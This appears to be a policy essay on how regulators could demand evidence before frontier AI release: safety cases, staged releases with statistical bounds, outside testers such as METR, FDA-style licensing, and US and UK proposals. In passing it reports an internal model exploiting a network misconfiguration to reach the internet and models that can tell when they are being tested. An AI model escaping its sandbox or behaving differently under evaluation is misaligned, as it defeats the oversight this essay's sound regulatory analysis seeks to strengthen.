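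In a safety case for the payments agent, the bank might claim that the agent won't hide a payment from its supervisors for more than an hour. The bank could support this by showing that the agent has no permission to edit the log, that a separate program compares the log with the accounts every hour, and that this program caught every discrepancy testers created. A reviewer can then challenge each part, for example by pointing out that the agent might be able to change the accounts.

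*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer can make, including that its model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Inability is the easiest to show. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* calls the usual method "proof by non-example": if a model does badly on multiple-choice biology questions, it probably can't help much with a biological weapon. That test is easy to run, but it no longer supports a claim of inability once models do well on it. Developers then have to run slow trials with people or rely on the other two arguments. Of the three, the trustworthiness argument is weakened most when models can tell they are being tested.

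Unknown failure modes weaken any safety case based on a list of hazards. Suppose a developer shows that all the failure modes on its list together cause severe harm at most once in ten million uses, but its tests cannot rule out unlisted severe failures as often as once in 10,000 uses. The upper limit on the total is then about one in 10,000, and eliminating every listed failure would hardly lower it. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate estimate for unlisted failures, and give more weight to precautions that work whatever the cause, such as a spending limit.

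A safety case can also become paperwork that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after contractors and officials had completed its safety case. The fire killed all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractors and officials had missed the danger partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

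Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR had no power to withhold permission. Where the developer bears the burden of proof, however, an inadequate argument is reason enough for a regulator to do so, even if it doesn't show that the models are dangerous.

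### Who tests, and with what access

Developers know their models best but have a reason to grade them generously. Lorica points out that governments struggle to hire enough people who understand the systems. Governments may, however, hold secret information about weapons that private testers lack. Private testing firms could provide more staff, but Lorica warns that they could fail as credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and many risky mortgage securities received top grades. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with independent standards and a long tradition of testing how products fail. A regulator could also reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the tester itself and paying it from a levy on developers.

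Testers also need to see more than the product. METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, using both tests and information requested from the companies. This approach makes sense when a company runs several unreleased models at once, but it makes the tester depend on the company's records, which outsiders may never see.

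### Evidence the public cannot see

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study, carried out between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and performance data on released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

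Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These are good terms for an outside reviewer, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions if they had been able to see it.

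The public can also get a more confident answer than the evidence supports. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

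METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a law had set a limit at twice the earlier pace, nobody could have proved from a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace whether Anthropic had exceeded it, so the outcome would have depended on who had the burden of proof.

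On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supported a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

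Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish methods that speed up AI research, since doing so would help its competitors and might hasten the acceleration that worries its critics. But as Byrne argues, a reason to keep something from the public doesn't justify keeping it from those who have to scrutinise the company. Bank examiners routinely read files that depositors never see. A regulator with the same access to AI companies could publish its conclusions, how confident it was and what kinds of evidence it had used. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the regulator wouldn't need the company's goodwill to keep its access.

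### How much evidence is enough

Rule-writers often leave open how to decide on incomplete test evidence. Inference Magazine counted 107 uses of the word "appropriate" in the safety and security section of the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The magazine asked whether a developer should pause training if it tells 100 copies of a model to plan a dangerous device and order the parts, and six succeed. It also asked whether the answer changes if 60 succeed. The draft gave no number. It suggested that an assessment of at least 20 business days could indicate that testers had enough time, but a developer can spend 20 days testing and learn very little.

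Inference Magazine concludes that the draft gave officials too much discretion. An official can limit that discretion by announcing before each round of tests what result would delay the release. This doesn't require knowing the right threshold for every model in advance, and it stops both sides from adjusting the standard once they have seen the score. The acceptable result should depend on how severe the failure is and how many people will use the model.

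### A staged release

Suppose a model has come through 30,000 realistic trials without a severe failure. The upper bound on the rate of severe failures is 3/30,000, or 0.0001. If the regulator will accept at most one expected severe failure in each stage of a release, it can permit 10,000 uses. If those are also clean, the record grows to 40,000 and the bound falls to 0.000075, which permits about 13,300 uses. Each stage is one third larger than the last, so the number of uses permitted in stage *k* is

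10,000 × (4/3)^(*k* − 1).

| Stage | Clean trials and uses so far | Uses permitted in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 13,300 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 133,000 |
| 20 | 7.1 million | 2.4 million |
| 33 | 299 million | about 100 million |

The model takes about 33 stages to reach one with 100 million uses, which some developers would consider a normal day's use. If the developer needs a week to check each stage, this takes almost eight months. At two days a stage, it takes more than nine weeks, and a developer that releases a model every ten weeks would nearly have the next one ready by then.

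The stages do limit the damage. If the model fails severely once in ten million uses, an immediate full release would cause about ten severe failures on the first day. Under the staged release, there is about an even chance that the first severe failure occurs by the end of stage 19. Each stage up to then exposes fewer than two million people, assuming each person uses the model once. Checking the record 33 times also doesn't make a wrong bound more likely, because the record at a later stage can be clean only if it was clean at every earlier stage.

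The scheme depends on people noticing every severe failure before the next stage begins. A customer will soon complain about a missing payment, but someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon won't report it, and the harm may come a year later. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. If the first 10,000 uses come from trusted business customers, they reveal little about what attackers will do.

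One expected failure may also be far too many. If a failure could kill thousands of people, a regulator might accept at most a 1% chance of a failure in each stage. After the same 30,000 clean trials, the regulator could then permit only 100 uses. Each stage would be about 0.3% larger than the last, and the model would need more than 4,000 stages to reach 100 million uses. When failures are that severe, a regulator can't justify a rapid mass release by counting clean trials and uses.

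### Evidence other than counting uses

A second safeguard can help more than a longer test record. Suppose a separate program blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user. Testers can easily study this filter's failures, because they can write dangerous answers themselves instead of waiting for the model to produce them. If the filter blocks all 300 test answers, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. If the filter and the model fail independently, the first stage can grow from 10,000 uses to one million, and the release takes 17 stages instead of 33. The regulator's confidence falls from 95% to about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

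Simulated conversations can add to the test record before anyone uses the model. With 30 million clean simulations instead of 30,000, the first stage could cover ten million uses, and the release would take nine stages. With the filter as well, the regulator could allow all 100 million uses at once.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The simulations have to resemble real use, and the program that grades them has to detect severe failures. The filter and the model may also fail together, for example if a request in a rare language confuses both. Testers should therefore try the filter on kinds of failure that its builders haven't seen.

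Developers can also make failures less severe. If the bank caps each payment at $1,000, ten hidden payments cost it at most $10,000, so it can start with many more than 10,000 payments. No such cap exists for help with weapons, so the regulator has to rely on filters, identity checks, or evidence that the model can't provide that help.

### When a permission ends

A permission should lapse when the system it covers changes substantially. New weights, internet access, a new group of customers or a much larger scale justify new tests. Developers make smaller changes constantly, and a full set of tests for each would halt their work. The regulator could require an automated set of tests for minor changes and the full set for major ones, and check at random whether companies classify their changes honestly. An expiry date is useful even for a model that hasn't changed, because attackers keep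 finding new methods.

After a serious incident, a regulator should narrow or suspend permission for the use involved, and testers should check other companies' models for the same failure. At present, the response depends on the companies. Lorica notes that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A law could make such a pause automatic and let a regulator decide when it ends. After the Hugging Face breach, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Britain's AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026).

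In the staged release, a model repaired after a severe failure would have to restart from the first stage, because the old record describes the model before the repair. This gives a developer at stage 25 a strong reason to conceal a failure or call it minor. The penalty for concealment would have to be worse for the developer than starting again, and customers and employees would need a way to report failures directly to the regulator.

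### Licensing AI like medicines

Several people have proposed licensing frontier AI as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call this approval regulation. A regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. The power to require tests and the power to decide on approval reinforce each other. Companies test more than they would on their own, because the regulator demands more evidence. They also have a reason to behave well over many years, since much of a drug company's future profit depends on medicines that the regulator hasn't yet approved.

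Carpenter and Ezell set out what has to be true for this to work, and compare medicines with frontier AI.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can identify the product | One molecule | Developers and customers keep modifying models and the software around them |
| Testers know what can go wrong | Mostly, as with liver damage | Some harms have no precedent, and nobody may have imagined them |
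| Regulators can see the tests | Companies register drugs before human trials | Developers share little and may not document internal tests |
| Products are harmless until sale | A failed drug usually stays on the shelf | Thieves can steal a model before its release |
| Regulators can find the companies | A manageable number | Few at present, but cheaper training could add more |

The first two differences matter most. Doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who take the same drug, but reports about one version of an AI model may not apply to the next. Carpenter and Ezell also write that testers tend to study dangers people have already imagined, as did the officials who designed bank stress tests before 2008. A licence could therefore give the public more confidence than the tests justify.

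Governments partly control the other conditions. A government could require companies to document their tests, and could send inspectors to read the results. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody supervises AI developers on that scale. Regulators might also detect unreported training through the companies that supply computing power, though this becomes harder as developers learn to train strong models with less of it. So Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI, but suggest that governments could learn from other kinds of regulation first.

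Evidence from medicine supports permissions that expire. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008 and submitted another eight for review. Once a product is on the market, its maker has little reason to finish the studies quickly. If the permission lapsed unless the company delivered the evidence by a deadline, the company would have a reason to finish on time.

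### Licensing without published criteria

The United States came close to approval regulation in 2026 without passing a law. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

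The episode is evidence that a government can stop a frontier model quickly with powers it already has, which weakens the claim that regulation is always too slow. But it gave companies little basis for predicting how the government would decide on test evidence. They had no published statement of what they had to show, who bore the burden of proof or what result would be enough. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

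Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, but not the criteria. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still publish the list of errors that lead to a fail. Without published criteria, a developer can't prepare for the test, and outsiders can't tell a decision about safety from a favour or a punishment.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law requiring safety testing of the most advanced models and said voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that the law would let the government halt the release of any frontier model it judged too dangerous. Smith wants Congress to pass the law in the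 first half of 2027.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that legislators authorise a series of measures in advance. Officials would begin by demanding more information, tests or safeguards, and could go on to restrict a developer's access to computing power. This suits incomplete evidence because officials can respond to an ambiguous result with a mild measure at once and a stronger one if later tests confirm the risk. The paper also proposes making reports of critical incidents compulsory and protecting companies that share near misses, so that they have less to fear from disclosing them.

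Two uses would be off limits to private companies from the start. A ban on AI designed to break encryption is fairly clear. It is much harder to apply the other ban, on AI that builds ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Lorica asks whether a company would break that ban if it used a coding agent to improve its training software, or let an agent run experiments and pick the best results.

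Microsoft would limit government testing to the "true frontier" and exempt open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. The exemption is defensible while open-weight models are well behind closed ones, because the government will already have tested models of similar ability. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it after a bad result, so one that reached the frontier would need the strongest evidence before release. Somebody also has to decide which models are at the frontier. In September, the British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included the question of whether companies should be able to decide this themselves.

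The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also let a government regulator block dangerous models, while the Great American AI Act would rely on independent assessors. Private assessors could probably start sooner than a new agency, but unless someone can stop a release, the developer can still choose to release a model after an unfavorable assessment.

The British government objects to legislating alone. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He feared that companies would withhold their most advanced models from Britain. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Days earlier, the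 head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

This objection is about bargaining power, so it would stand even if the tests were perfect. It has some force, because Britain is a small market compared with the United States or the EU, and companies could withdraw the access from which the institute learns a great deal. But voluntary access is not secure either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, and it was not reacting to any British law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's code of practice instead of leaving Europe, though the EU is a much larger market than Britain. Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

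The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has been more open to a law. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that no country could deal with these challenges alone and that Britain would make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, but also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate with four inspectors. Britain created that inspectorate without waiting for other countries to do the same.

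Microsoft proposes that governments recognise each other's tests when their requirements and methods are equivalent. That would answer part of Reynolds's objection. If Britain accepted a test that a developer had already passed in the United States, a British testing law would add little cost or delay, and companies would have less reason to withhold their models.
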